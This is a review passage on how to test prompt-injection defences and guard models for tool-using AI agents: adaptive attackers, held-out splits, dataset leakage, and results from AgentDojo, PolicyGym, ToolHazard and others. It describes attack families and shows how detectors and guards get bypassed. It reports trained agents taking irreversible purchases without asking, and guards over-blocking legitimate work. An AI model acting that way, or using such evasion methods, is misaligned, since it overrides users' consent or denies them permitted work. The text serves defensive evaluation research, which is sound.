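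An output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, so the true total may be 30,000.) But the scoring program also searched for exact text, so a reply that disclosed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They don't report how often the filter blocked ordinary replies. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

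Layering imperfect defences may be more useful than their individual failures suggest. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single complete secret scores 0.30, so no complete secret got out.

### A permission check that held

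Permission checks outside the model may be harder to defeat, because persuading the model isn't enough if the code still blocks the action. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. To find out whether permission checks would fail in the same way, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call in code against rules that a language model writes and updates.

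The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, working on 24 AgentDojo user tasks. Averaged over three environments and three runs, attack success was 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. A further attack, designed to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action, succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, so it can't have been a strong test. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the new wording also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker could use whichever version worked better in each environment, which would raise the average to 4.8%. They say the result is consistent with permission checks being harder targets but doesn't prove it. They tested one defence, one weak model and one adaptive template, and did not try an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed.

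*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence. The paper's automated attacker revises each injection using only its record of successes. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the automated attacker got past all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, for example, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

A check can withstand adaptive attacks and still do more harm than good. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent lowered average utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On AgentDyn, as described earlier, GPT-4o completed few normal tasks under Progent.

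The choice of user tasks also affects attack success. In the AutoDojo tests, attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action open, such as by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. A test with only precise requests would underestimate the risk to users who give open-ended ones.

### Splitting the attacker's tasks

Attackers can also overfit to the test tasks. Suppose a program tries 50 attack wordings on the same 20 tasks, and each wording would succeed on 10% of tasks in the long run. If the results are independent, the best wording will succeed on about 27% of the tasks by luck, but it should succeed on only 10% of new ones. Reporting 27% would make the policy look worse than it is against an attacker who can't tune to the exact task.

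The remedy is to split the attacker's tasks as well. The evaluator freezes the policy, lets the attacker develop attacks on one set of tasks, and then measures the best attack on tasks that weren't used to develop it. If the policy is meant to keep learning, the evaluator freezes the learning procedure instead. The designers shouldn't see the attacks until the test is over.

CAISI's January 2025 evaluation is an early example of this split. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a random subset of AgentDojo's workspace tasks. On held-out workspace tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment. CAISI tested the model without an added safety policy,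 but an evaluator could use the same design to test an agent with one.

The right split depends on what a real attacker would know. An attacker who plants text in a hotel review can't know which request the agent will be handling when it reads the review, so AutoDojo scores each injection across several user requests. An attacker who can rehearse the same request against a copy of the agent can tune the attack to that exact case. Testing both kinds of attacker would show how much the extra knowledge helps.

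Attacks can also transfer from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a follow-up to the 2025 evaluation, highlights the same asymmetry. Attacks that worked on weak agents are therefore a poor test of a strong one. Attacks developed against an agent before a policy was added are probably also a poor test of the agent with the policy.

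### Making adaptive tests comparable

Critics often object that adaptive tests are hard to repeat and compare. Ma and colleagues, who built AutoDojo, argue that attacks developed with human help are neither reproducible nor scalable. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same attack because comparing defences means little if one of them faced a stronger attacker. A weak attacker also makes any policy look good, as may have happened with Progent. Even in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where participants attacked anonymised models, effort was uneven and a few skilled people found a disproportionate share of the attacks.

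Evaluators can answer much of this objection by fixing and publishing the attacker's budget. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, allows 200 complete runs of the agent per test case. A full description of the budget would also include the attacking model, the feedback it received and whether it had information about how the policy worked. Evaluators should also run the same attacker against the undefended agent, because otherwise nobody can tell how many attacks the policy prevented.

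Reporting fixed and adaptive results side by side also helps. The fixed test is easy to repeat and shows whether the policy still stops known attacks, while the adaptive test better indicates how it will cope with a determined attacker. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) reports results for four fixed attacks and two adaptive ones for each defence, and repeats the fixed tests four times to show how much the results vary. Its action-checking variant did less well under both adaptive attacks, which the fixed results alone would not have revealed.

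Attacks given the same budget can still be stronger against some policies than others. An attacking program designed to get past text filters may spend its attempts on methods that don't work against a permission check, so its success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Human testers can try approaches that the program's designers did not think of. Evaluators can then add those approaches to the program and rerun it on every policy.

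Publishing the attack text would let others repeat a test exactly, but designers could then build their next policies around it, and it would test only known attacks. Publishing the attacking program and its budget instead makes the test harder to repeat exactly but keeps it useful for longer, because the program can write new attacks for each policy.

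## Which things to keep apart: examples, tasks, tools, environments and sources

A held-out task is never new in every way. A held-out AgentDojo banking task still involves the same bank, the same tools and usually the same attack wording as the banking tasks used to build the policy. A policy can therefore do well on the test by relying on whatever stayed the same.

### A ladder of separation

The table lists six things an evaluator can change, roughly from the smallest change to the largest. Each row describes an invented policy that passes by using a shortcut but would fail if the evaluator also made the next change.

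| What is new | Shortcut that passes | Why it fails at the next rung |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Allow payments only in requests that fit the pattern "pay the bill in this file" | A new task, such as refunding a friend, doesn't fit the pattern |
| Task | Check every call to the tool named `send_money` | A new tool named `transfer_funds` goes unchecked |
| Tool | Hold the agent to the plan it made at the start | In a new environment, a checkout page demands a login that nobody planned |
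| Environment | Delete any text that contains the benchmark's stock attack phrase | A new family of attacks doesn't use the phrase |
| Attack family | Learn how the harmless prompts in one collection look and flag everything else | Harmless prompts from another source look different |
| Data source | Look for habits that all published attacks share | An adaptive attacker drops those habits |

The order is only a rough guide, since an evaluator can put a new kind of attack into a familiar environment. Listing what was new in a test is safer than just calling the test "held-out".

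When data is split at random, the test set often contains little more than rewordings of the training examples. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) trained a detector on prompts assembled from templates and tested it on a random tenth of the training pool. The detector classified every test prompt correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. *DriftNet* (2026), which detects attacks in records of agent sessions, uses a stricter split in which no task template appears in both the training and test sets.

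A model tested on new tasks can still rely on familiar tool names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use a set of tools, then kept one tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid using it. The model often called the tool anyway, and its accuracy was about 50 points lower than with the original tools. A version trained by reinforcement learning made fewer of these mistakes. Both were ordinary agents, not safety policies, but a guard trained to judge tool calls could also learn to rely on tool names.

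A new environment is a harder test. For example, ActGov's rules blocked most normal tasks on an unfamiliar benchmark. But a new environment may reuse old attacks. Li and colleagues' AgentDyn uses AgentDojo's stock attack wording by default, so a filter that recognised this wording could stop attacks on both benchmarks.

Akhi tested a detector on three kinds of attack withheld from training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy was 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% that flagging every prompt would have scored. In repeat runs, the detector caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks.

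A stricter holdout doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of attacks with no false alarms. But all four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so they may have more in common than Akhi's three. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the detector may have used the shortcut described in the fifth row of the table.

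### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much detectors depend on the source of their data. The experiment used 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful information, attempts to extract passwords, and injections hidden in emails and tool results. The harmless ones included ordinary questions and emails from the company Enron.

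Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. With Llama-3.1-8B, these were 4,096 numbers per prompt from the final layer at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to weight these numbers and estimate the probability that a prompt was malicious.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of malicious prompts a classifier catches against the share of harmless prompts it flags, as the alarm threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

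Fomin compared three ways of testing the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | What the classifier had not seen | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | A random fifth of the prompts, with each fifth taking a turn as the test | 0.996 |
| Ordinary test sets | The official test prompts of six of the datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Every prompt from one dataset, with each dataset taking a turn as the test | 0.912 |

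The share of pairs that the classifier ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, about 22 times as many, though an AUC of 0.912 may still sound good. Across four models, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 0.080 to 0.165 higher than leave-one-dataset-out testing. The results for a given dataset also depended heavily on the model. The classifier caught 98.9% of attacks from the InjecAgent dataset using Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but none using those of a small Qwen model.

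Some of the drop in AUC could come from how it was calculated. Each round trains a new classifier, and Fomin pools the scores from all of them, although a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for each classifier. But accuracy also fell within single datasets, where this problem doesn't arise. On a collection of password-extraction attempts, it fell from 99.5% on the ordinary test set to 79.4% when the whole dataset was held out. On another dataset, it fell by only 1.2 points.

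The likely cause is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised one of them could label its prompts correctly from that alone. For example, it could learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. When Fomin trained classifiers to name the dataset a prompt came from, they were right up to 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset.

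These shortcuts may not cause the whole gap, and Fomin doesn't claim they do. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. The gap also remained on datasets that mixed harmless and malicious prompts.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier on features that hide which dataset a prompt came from. They changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets gave the worst result. It improved accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but reduced it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the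 information that identifies an attack.

Even leave-one-dataset-out testing can leak. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so some "unseen" prompts were still in the training data. An evaluator should remove such copies before splitting the data, as one of the evaluations in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does.

Datasets differ in many ways at once, including topics, attack wording and format. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) separated some of these differences by testing 15 published detectors, each with its alarm threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs. None of the BIPIA test attacks appeared word for word in PIGuard's training data, but 1,116 other BIPIA inputs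 did, so PIGuard had trained on the format even though the attack text was held out.

PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product names in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop and an airline. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was new.

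Detectors' rankings on false alarms carried over between benchmarks better than their rankings on detection. Liu ranked the detectors on AgentDojo and τ-bench and measured how closely the two orders agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. But false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor guide to false alarms on either benchmark. For example, ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless tool outputs.

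### Pairs that share a task or an attacker's goal

Because AgentDojo and AgentDyn pair every user task with every attacker goal, splitting the pairs at random produces test pairs that are new only as combinations. Suppose each user task appears with nine attacker goals, as in AgentDojo's banking environment, and a coin flip sends each pair to the training set or the test set. The chance that a given task has no pair in the training set is

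(1/2)^9 = 1/512

There is a 97% chance that all 16 user tasks appear in training. Each attacker goal belongs to 16 pairs, so the chance that it is absent from training is 1 in 65,536. A policy could therefore memorise every task and every goal, even though none of the test pairs appeared in training.

Biologists met the same problem when predicting which proteins interact. *SPRINT* recounts that Park and Marcotte noticed prediction methods did much better on test pairs whose proteins also appeared in the training data. One shared protein can be enough to improve the result. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that a model can learn that a certain protein interacts with many others, then predict an interaction whenever that protein appears. Similarly, a guard could learn to treat any email to a certain address as an attack, whatever the user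 asked for.

Leakage can greatly inflate test results. *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction* reports that methods with published accuracies as high as 97% fell to chance level when researchers kept similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets. Yet *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, a review of a field with the same kind of paired data, found that 57 of 60 studies didn't discuss leakage.

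The remedy is to split the user tasks and attacker goals before pairing them. AgentDyn's household environment has 20 user tasks and 10 attacker goals, so halving each list gives four cells of 50 pairs.

| | 5 familiar attacker goals | 5 new attacker goals |
|---|---|---|
| **10 familiar user tasks** | 50 pairs for building the policy | 50 mixed pairs |
| **10 new user tasks** | 50 mixed pairs | 50 pairs new on both sides |

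The 100 mixed pairs show whether the policy fails on new user tasks or new attackers' goals. Suppose attacks succeed in 2 of the 50 pairs with new tasks and familiar goals, 15 of the 50 with familiar tasks and new goals, and 16 of the 50 where both are new. The policy has probably learned to recognise the familiar goals, and its designer should work on attackers' goals before collecting more user tasks. If attack success stays low but the agent stops finishing new user tasks, the rules probably fit the familiar tasks too closely.

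The designer must also avoid using the ten new user tasks when checking the policy on normal tasks. Otherwise, only the attacks will be new. To test the policy on new combinations of familiar tasks and goals, an evaluator can set aside ten of the 50 building pairs, following the one-fifth share used in *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction*.

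The cells shouldn't always count equally, because some combinations may be more common than others. In one database of human protein interactions, both proteins were familiar in 19.2% of pairs, only one in 49.2%, and neither in 31.6%. An accounts agent that does the same few jobs every week will mostly meet familiar tasks, but attackers can invent new goals at any time, so its operator should give most weight to the cell with familiar tasks and new goals.

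The main drawback is that the designer can build on only a quarter of the pairs. An evaluator can run the experiment four times, using a different cell as the building set each time. This tests the method of building policies rather than any single policy, because each round produces a different one.

### Matching the holdout to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from its training tasks. The paper sorts 17 agent benchmarks by how general a skill they seem to measure and checks whether each one has a held-out set suited to that level of generality.

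| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do so or plan to |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | Other examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The paper's main example is STeP, a web agent that led the ranking on WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of six websites. STeP contains hand-written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, it opens a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. This suited STeP's developers, who wanted reusable procedures for tasks known in advance. But the agent's 35.8% success rate on WebArena would mislead a company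 that wanted an agent for other websites.

Later work calls for stricter tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the split must separate environments as well as tasks, though its own example requires only new WebArena tasks and treats different websites as an ideal. ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?* argues that a general agent has to demonstrate its ability in unseen environments, but finds that current benchmarks make this difficult because their interfaces differ. One expects the agent to chat with a customer, while another expects it to type commands. A guarded agent may therefore fail in a new environment because its interface doesn't fit. Running the unguarded agent there is a simple way to check.

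It also matters whether the claim is about a finished policy or a method for making policies. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a method that works when refitted to each setting and an agent that works in settings it was never fitted to. CaMeL, the defence that compiles a request into a fixed program, needs so many rules written for each environment that Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests. A fair test of such a method would let its designers use some of a new environment's tasks to write rules, then score those rules on the remaining tasks. Leave-one-dataset-out testing also scores a method, so if a company then trains its final classifier on all 18 datasets, that classifier has no held-out score of its own.

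An evaluator can also reject a sound policy by testing it too far from its intended use. In Liu's comparison, the two best detectors for AgentDojo's tool outputs, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, caught 82.2% and 73.8% of attacks. They caught 100% and 90.8% on τ-bench, but only 37.7% and 3.5% on BIPIA. BIPIA differs in format and includes attacks that merely ask for an unrelated, harmless task, which nearly every detector missed. Its scores are a strong reason to reject either detector for an assistant that answers questions about emails, but a weak reason if the agent reads structured records and its operator mainly fears stolen money.

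Fomin points out that leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets don't resemble the prompts a detector will receive in use. A larger holdout doesn't always make the test harder. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack, accuracy on requests for harmful information fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but accuracy on one set of email attacks rose by 9.9 points.

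What to hold out depends on what the operator wants to claim. To claim that a policy works for its accounts agent, the operator needs to test it on new tasks in the same environment. To claim that the policy will keep working when tools are added, the operator needs to test it with new tools. To claim that other companies can use it, the operator needs to test it in new environments with new data sources. If a policy passes the first test and fails the last, the operator can still use it in the accounts department but shouldn't sell it to other companies.

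This reasoning works better for normal tasks than for attacks. An operator can limit an agent to one environment but can't limit attackers to one attack family. Even a narrow security claim therefore needs tests with new attack families and, ideally, attacks from another source.

Normal tasks then have to change in the same way as the attacks. Akhi's detector missed most of the encoded attacks at first. Adding 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks to its training data raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two kinds of attack and harmless prompts. The improvement also held for attacks built from new templates. But on 50 harmless prompts in new encodings, the detector correctly let through only 9.3%, down from 92.0%.

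## How to build the splits for a tool environment

The steps below build the splits once an evaluator has decided what to hold out. They settle what goes into the test set before anyone starts on the policy, because someone who writes the policy first will tend to write test tasks that suit it.

1. State the deployment claim.
2. List the environments, tools, task templates and attacker goals, and every place where hostile text can enter.
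3. Assign whole groups from these lists to training, development or test.
4. Give each task a starting state that a program can restore, and write code that checks the user's goal and the attacker's.
5. Make a clean twin of each attacked task.
6. Remove near-duplicates across the sets.
7. Have people review the labels.
8. Build the policy on the training and development sets, then freeze it.
9. Run the test once, and log every access to it.

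Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *AgentPolicyForge* when they built PolicyGym, a dataset for training and testing guard models. Their guard reads the user's request, the agent's proposed tool call, the visible state of the workspace and a set of written rules, then allows or blocks the call. The rules come in ten families, such as caps on payments, bans on transfers at night and limits on whose records a user may change. The paper calls these rules policies, but the safety policy under test is the guard.

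### Choosing the groups first

The claim that a guard "makes our agent safe" can't be tested until it is specific about the users' work, the attacker's way in and how the agent's tools will change. For example, a company could claim that its accounts agent will pay as many invoices as before, obey fewer instructions hidden in suppliers' emails, and continue to do both after the company adds payroll tools. Payroll tasks would then belong only in the test set.

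The places where hostile text can enter are the hardest part of the list to complete by hand. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write whole environments and a program to search each one for these places. The program first picks out stored fields that can hold free text, such as a comment or a patient's medical history. It then keeps the fields that have both a tool that writes to them and a tool that reads them. Finally, it runs the user's task without an attack and keeps only the fields that the agent reads during that run.

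For the training set, removing unread attacks and badly built cases cut 1,800 candidates to 1,040. An evaluator who left unread attacks in a test would count them as attacks that the policy resisted. If an agent fell for 36% of 1,040 working attacks, its attack success rate over all 1,800 would appear to be 21%. The evaluator should use runs of the unguarded agent to choose which fields to place attacks in. Otherwise, a policy that protects the agent by keeping it away from hostile text would get no credit.

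The next step is to assign groups rather than single tasks. PolicyGym draws on Agent World Model's 1,000 generated scenarios, each with its own database and tools. Shang and colleagues grouped scenarios whose names differed only in a final number. They generated training data from 698 scenarios in 298 groups. Their near test uses 187 other scenarios from 81 of those groups, and their far test uses 67 scenarios from 62 groups that supplied no training data. They warn that two groups with different names may still cover the same kind of business.

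Comparing environment names is still a quick way to check for overlap. Mou and colleagues describe their 60 training environments and 28 test environments as disjoint, but both lists include a product review system for an online shop under the same name. The two may have different code, and one environment in 28 can't change the results much. The names also show that more than half of the test environments concern health or fitness, so an average over them is a weak guide to how an agent would behave at a bank.

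### States, checks and clean twins

Every run has to start from the same state. Otherwise, a payment in one run changes the bank balance in the next, and the order of the runs affects the scores.

PolicyGym pairs each rule template with code that checks the rule. A program fills in a transfer tool and a limit, so "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes "Each transfer must not exceed $500", and the code compares the proposed amount with the limit. One Claude model then wrote a request meant to produce either a violation or a compliant call. Another, acting as the agent, proposed the calls without having seen the rules. The program ran the calls and recorded what happened. Shang and colleagues based the labels on the calls the agent proposed, because a request designed to break a rule sometimes leads to a harmless call.

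Code can check the final state or the whole history of a run. ToolHazard's checks cover only the final state, which lets the agent reach the goal by any route. But they can miss harm that leaves no trace there, such as reading a colleague's medical record. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) checks the history. If an agent publishes a document with an outdated test report and then renews the report, the final state looks fine, but the run still counts as a violation. The final state is usually enough to judge whether the agent met the user's goal, but the check for harm should also cover the history.

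Shen also runs two reference solutions for each task, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them. The first shows that the agent can do the task safely, so a refusal means losing useful work. The second shows that the violation is possible, so a policy gets no credit for preventing something that could never happen.

A clean twin is the same task in the same state without the attack. AgentDojo's normal tasks are clean twins. A stricter twin replaces the hostile text with harmless text of about the same length, because deleting the hostile text also shortens what the agent reads.

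When the harmful request comes from the user, deleting it leaves no task. Shen instead changes the permission and keeps everything else the same. For example, an agent that buys extra computing time breaks the rules if its allowance is small but not if the allowance is large, even though the work and the result are identical. A guard that blocks both versions has learned to react to the action and ignore the permission. PolicyGym has equal numbers of violating and compliant episodes, but they don't seem to be matched pairs, so its guard may partly rely on differences in subject matter.

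### Duplicates, labels and the single run

Two records can describe the same case in different words, so an evaluator has to compare their meaning as well as their wording. Shang and colleagues gave each record a key made of the label, the rule's limit, the operation and the arguments that decide the case, and allowed each key in only one set. They also measured how similar each test request was to its closest training request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.049, and no request matched exactly. The written rules were more alike, with a median of 0.217 and one exact match, as expected when the same templates produce both sets.

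Strict checks by code cut the near test from 1,620 candidate episodes to 1,183, and human review and balancing then cut it to 1,070. The same steps cut the far test from 540 to 334 and then to 304. The reviewer removed cases with doubtful labels instead of correcting them. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, because cases that neither code nor a person can settle are likely to be hard for a guard too. In a later blind review of 100 episodes, a person agreed with 98 of the labels.

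The unreviewed training records show why this step is worth the effort. Code found 1,095 violations among them, but the model that labeled them had marked 180 of these (16%) as compliant. Nobody has determined which was right in each case. When code checks whether an agent succeeded, people should review the results in the same way. Three students did this for ToolHazard and agreed with more than 95% of the results they sampled.

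Freezing the policy means fixing everything that can change a score, including the prompt, the model version and the rule for blocking. PolicyGym's guard can answer "verify" as well as "block". Before training, it let through 19.6% of violations in the near test when only "block" stopped a call, and 3.2% when "verify" did too. Letting "verify" stop calls also raised over-blocking from 3.6% to 14.6%. An evaluator who picked the rule after seeing these figures could make the same guard look lax or strict.

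The designers should not be able to open the test set. They can submit the frozen policy to a server that runs the test and returns the scores. HarnessOpt-Bench uses a similar setup. A log should record who ran which version, when, and which results they saw. It should include runs that crashed, since a partial run can reveal which tasks fail.

Such a log would have been useful for PolicyGym. Shang and colleagues plot the guard's test scores after each of ten training rounds, although they did not train on test results and their comparisons use the last round. They also chose one of three prompts because it over-blocked least and flagged the most violations. The scores they report for the prompts are test scores, so they may have used the test sets to make that choice. This probably had little effect on the main comparison, since the guard used the same prompt before and after training.

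### What PolicyGym's two tests found

The guard model was Qwen3-14B. In each round of training, an attacking model used an archive of attack strategies to write new requests, and the guard then trained on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls. The archive stayed at 18 strategies in one version of the experiment and grew to 25 in the other, where the program added strategies that had worked against the guard on training scenarios.

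The table gives percentages of episodes. A violation counts as missed if the forbidden call runs before the guard blocks anything. In the first row, the agent has no guard but has read the rules.

| Setup | Near: missed | Near: over-blocked | Far: missed | Far: over-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 14.77 | 8.79 | 13.16 | 9.21 |
| Untrained guard | 19.63 | 3.55 | 17.11 | 1.97 |
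| Guard trained with the fixed archive | 10.84 | 6.73 | 9.21 | 5.92 |
| Guard trained with the growing archive | 8.22 | 7.48 | 7.89 | 5.92 |

Every violation in the tests uses a tool that the rules permit. For example, the agent may be allowed to call the transfer tool, but not with the amount or for the customer in that episode. A guard that checked only tool names would miss all 687 violating episodes, so the trained guard must have learned something about arguments and context. Training more than halved the missed violations, but it doubled over-blocking on the near test and tripled it on the far test.

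The new strategies in the growing archive made the guard more likely to block calls, with little sign that they made it better at recognising violations. The growing-archive guard missed 44 violations in the near test, compared with 58 for the fixed-archive guard. But in 13 of the 15 episodes that only the growing-archive guard stopped, the fixed-archive guard had answered "verify". If "verify" also stops a call, the fixed-archive guard does slightly better, with one fewer miss on each test. The comparison rests on one training run of each version.

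The far scores are about as good as the near ones, but Shang and colleagues don't claim that the guard would work anywhere. Both tests use the same ten families of rules and the same collection of generated scenarios, so the far test changes the setting and little else. In a small pilot outside that collection, with 180 cases in which another model simulated the tools, training cut missed violations from 20.0% to 2.2% but raised over-blocking from 34.4% to 47.8%. Over-blocking was already high before training, so training explains only part of the problem. Even so, an operator who relied on the far test's over-blocking rate of 5.92% would have greatly underestimated the rate in the pilot.

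The test sets also don't measure how often the guard's blocks would be correct in real use, because half of their episodes contain a violation by design. On the near test, about 92% of the episodes the guard blocks are violations. If only 1% of 10,000 real episodes contained a violation, the guard would, at the same error rates, block 92 of the 100 violations and 741 of the 9,900 compliant episodes, so only 11% of its blocks would be correct.

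Whether the training was worthwhile also depends on how common violations are. On the balanced near test, the trained guard is better than the untrained one when a violation does more than 0.34 *V* of harm, where *V* is the value of a completed task. If only 1% of episodes contain a violation, the break-even point rises to about 34 *V*. Both figures are calculated as if every over-blocked episode were a lost task, but Shang and colleagues measured blocks, not task completion.

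### ToolHazard and the value of a clean training control

ToolHazard trained the agent itself, then tested it in the 28 held-out environments, which contain 87 tasks and 512 tools. It also tested the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers. One comparison model had the same kinds of training but without any attacks. The table gives the results in percent for Qwen3-8B. "Tasks done" means the agent met the user's goal while under attack.

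| Training | New environments: tasks done | New environments: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 29.2 |
| Without attacks | 73.9 | 19.3 | 46.5 | 27.1 |
| With attacks | 75.9 | 18.1 | 52.1 | 18.3 |

Ordinary practice at using tools accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the new environments, where attack success halved. Without the middle row, a reader would credit that improvement to the attacks. On AgentDojo, most of the improvement did come from training with attacks. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, training without attacks raised attack success in the new environments from 25.1% to 32.4%, and training with attacks lowered it to 22.8%.

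Mou and colleagues also withheld three of their six attack wordings from training. Attack success on those three fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, which they take as evidence that the protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks. But the model trained without any attacks reached 28.8%, so training on the other three wordings lowered the rate by less than two more percentage points. Training on all six lowered it only to 25.5%.

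These results don't include a separate score for the trained models on clean twins. The models finished more work under attack than before training, so they can't have become safe by refusing everything. But without that score, we can't calculate the change in benign utility used in the net-benefit formula.

### From the office to the shop

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, used training and test environments that differed more. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on office tasks such as scheduling meetings and replying to emails. They then tested it in an online shop whose 17 tools share no names or arguments with the office tools. The system prompt gave the same rules in both environments, including one to ask the user before any irreversible action. A program replayed each run and counted the rule violations.

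Training raised the model's success rate on new office tasks of familiar kinds from 52.6% to 99.2%. On a harder office test that added unfamiliar kinds of task and irrelevant tools, the rate rose from 51.7% to 81.5%. In the shop, a new domain, it rose from 74.4% to 82.6%, so by this measure the training carried over, though less strongly.

Training reduced the number of irreversible actions taken without confirmation in familiar office tasks but increased it in shop tasks. In 498 office tasks, the untrained model made 94 such calls, and the first trained version made none. In 547 shop tasks, the untrained model made 7, the first trained version made 37, and the version with the 82.6% success rate made 24. When a customer wanted to buy something, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask before using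 particular tools but had not learned a general rule about irreversible actions.

Three other small models also made more of these calls in the shop after training, but their increases are weaker evidence because they completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks before training and so had few chances to buy or cancel anything. Qwen3-4B completed three quarters of the tasks before training, which makes its increase from 7 to 24 more convincing.

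The researchers then wrote each tool's effects into its description, renamed the office tools in part of the training data, and trained another version, which made 19 unconfirmed calls on the same shop tasks. They designed this remedy in response to the shop's scores, so a fair test of it would need a third domain, such as a travel agency.

### A full design for an office assistant

Suppose a company has an office assistant that works in five domains: email, calendar, files, contacts and travel. The company plans to add purchasing, payroll and recruitment, and wants to claim that its safety policy works now and will keep working after the additions. The evaluator writes 30 tasks for each of the eight domains, or 240 in total.

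The evaluator gives the designers 20 tasks from each of the five current domains and puts the other 10 in the near test. The near test then has 50 tasks, and the designers have 100, which they might divide into 70 for training and 30 for development. If the 30 tasks in a domain come from 15 templates with two tasks each, the evaluator assigns whole templates, 10 to the designers and 5 to the near test. All 90 tasks from the three planned domains go in the far test.

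The evaluator also chooses six families of attack. The designers may see four of them: a forged note from the user, a fake error message, an invented company rule and a false record of an earlier conversation. The evaluator withholds the other two, which are encoded instructions and instructions split between two documents. Each test task runs once without an attack and once with an attack from each family.

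| | Near test (50 tasks) | Far test (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 50 | 90 |
| Four known attack families | 200 | 360 |
| Two withheld attack families | 100 | 180 |

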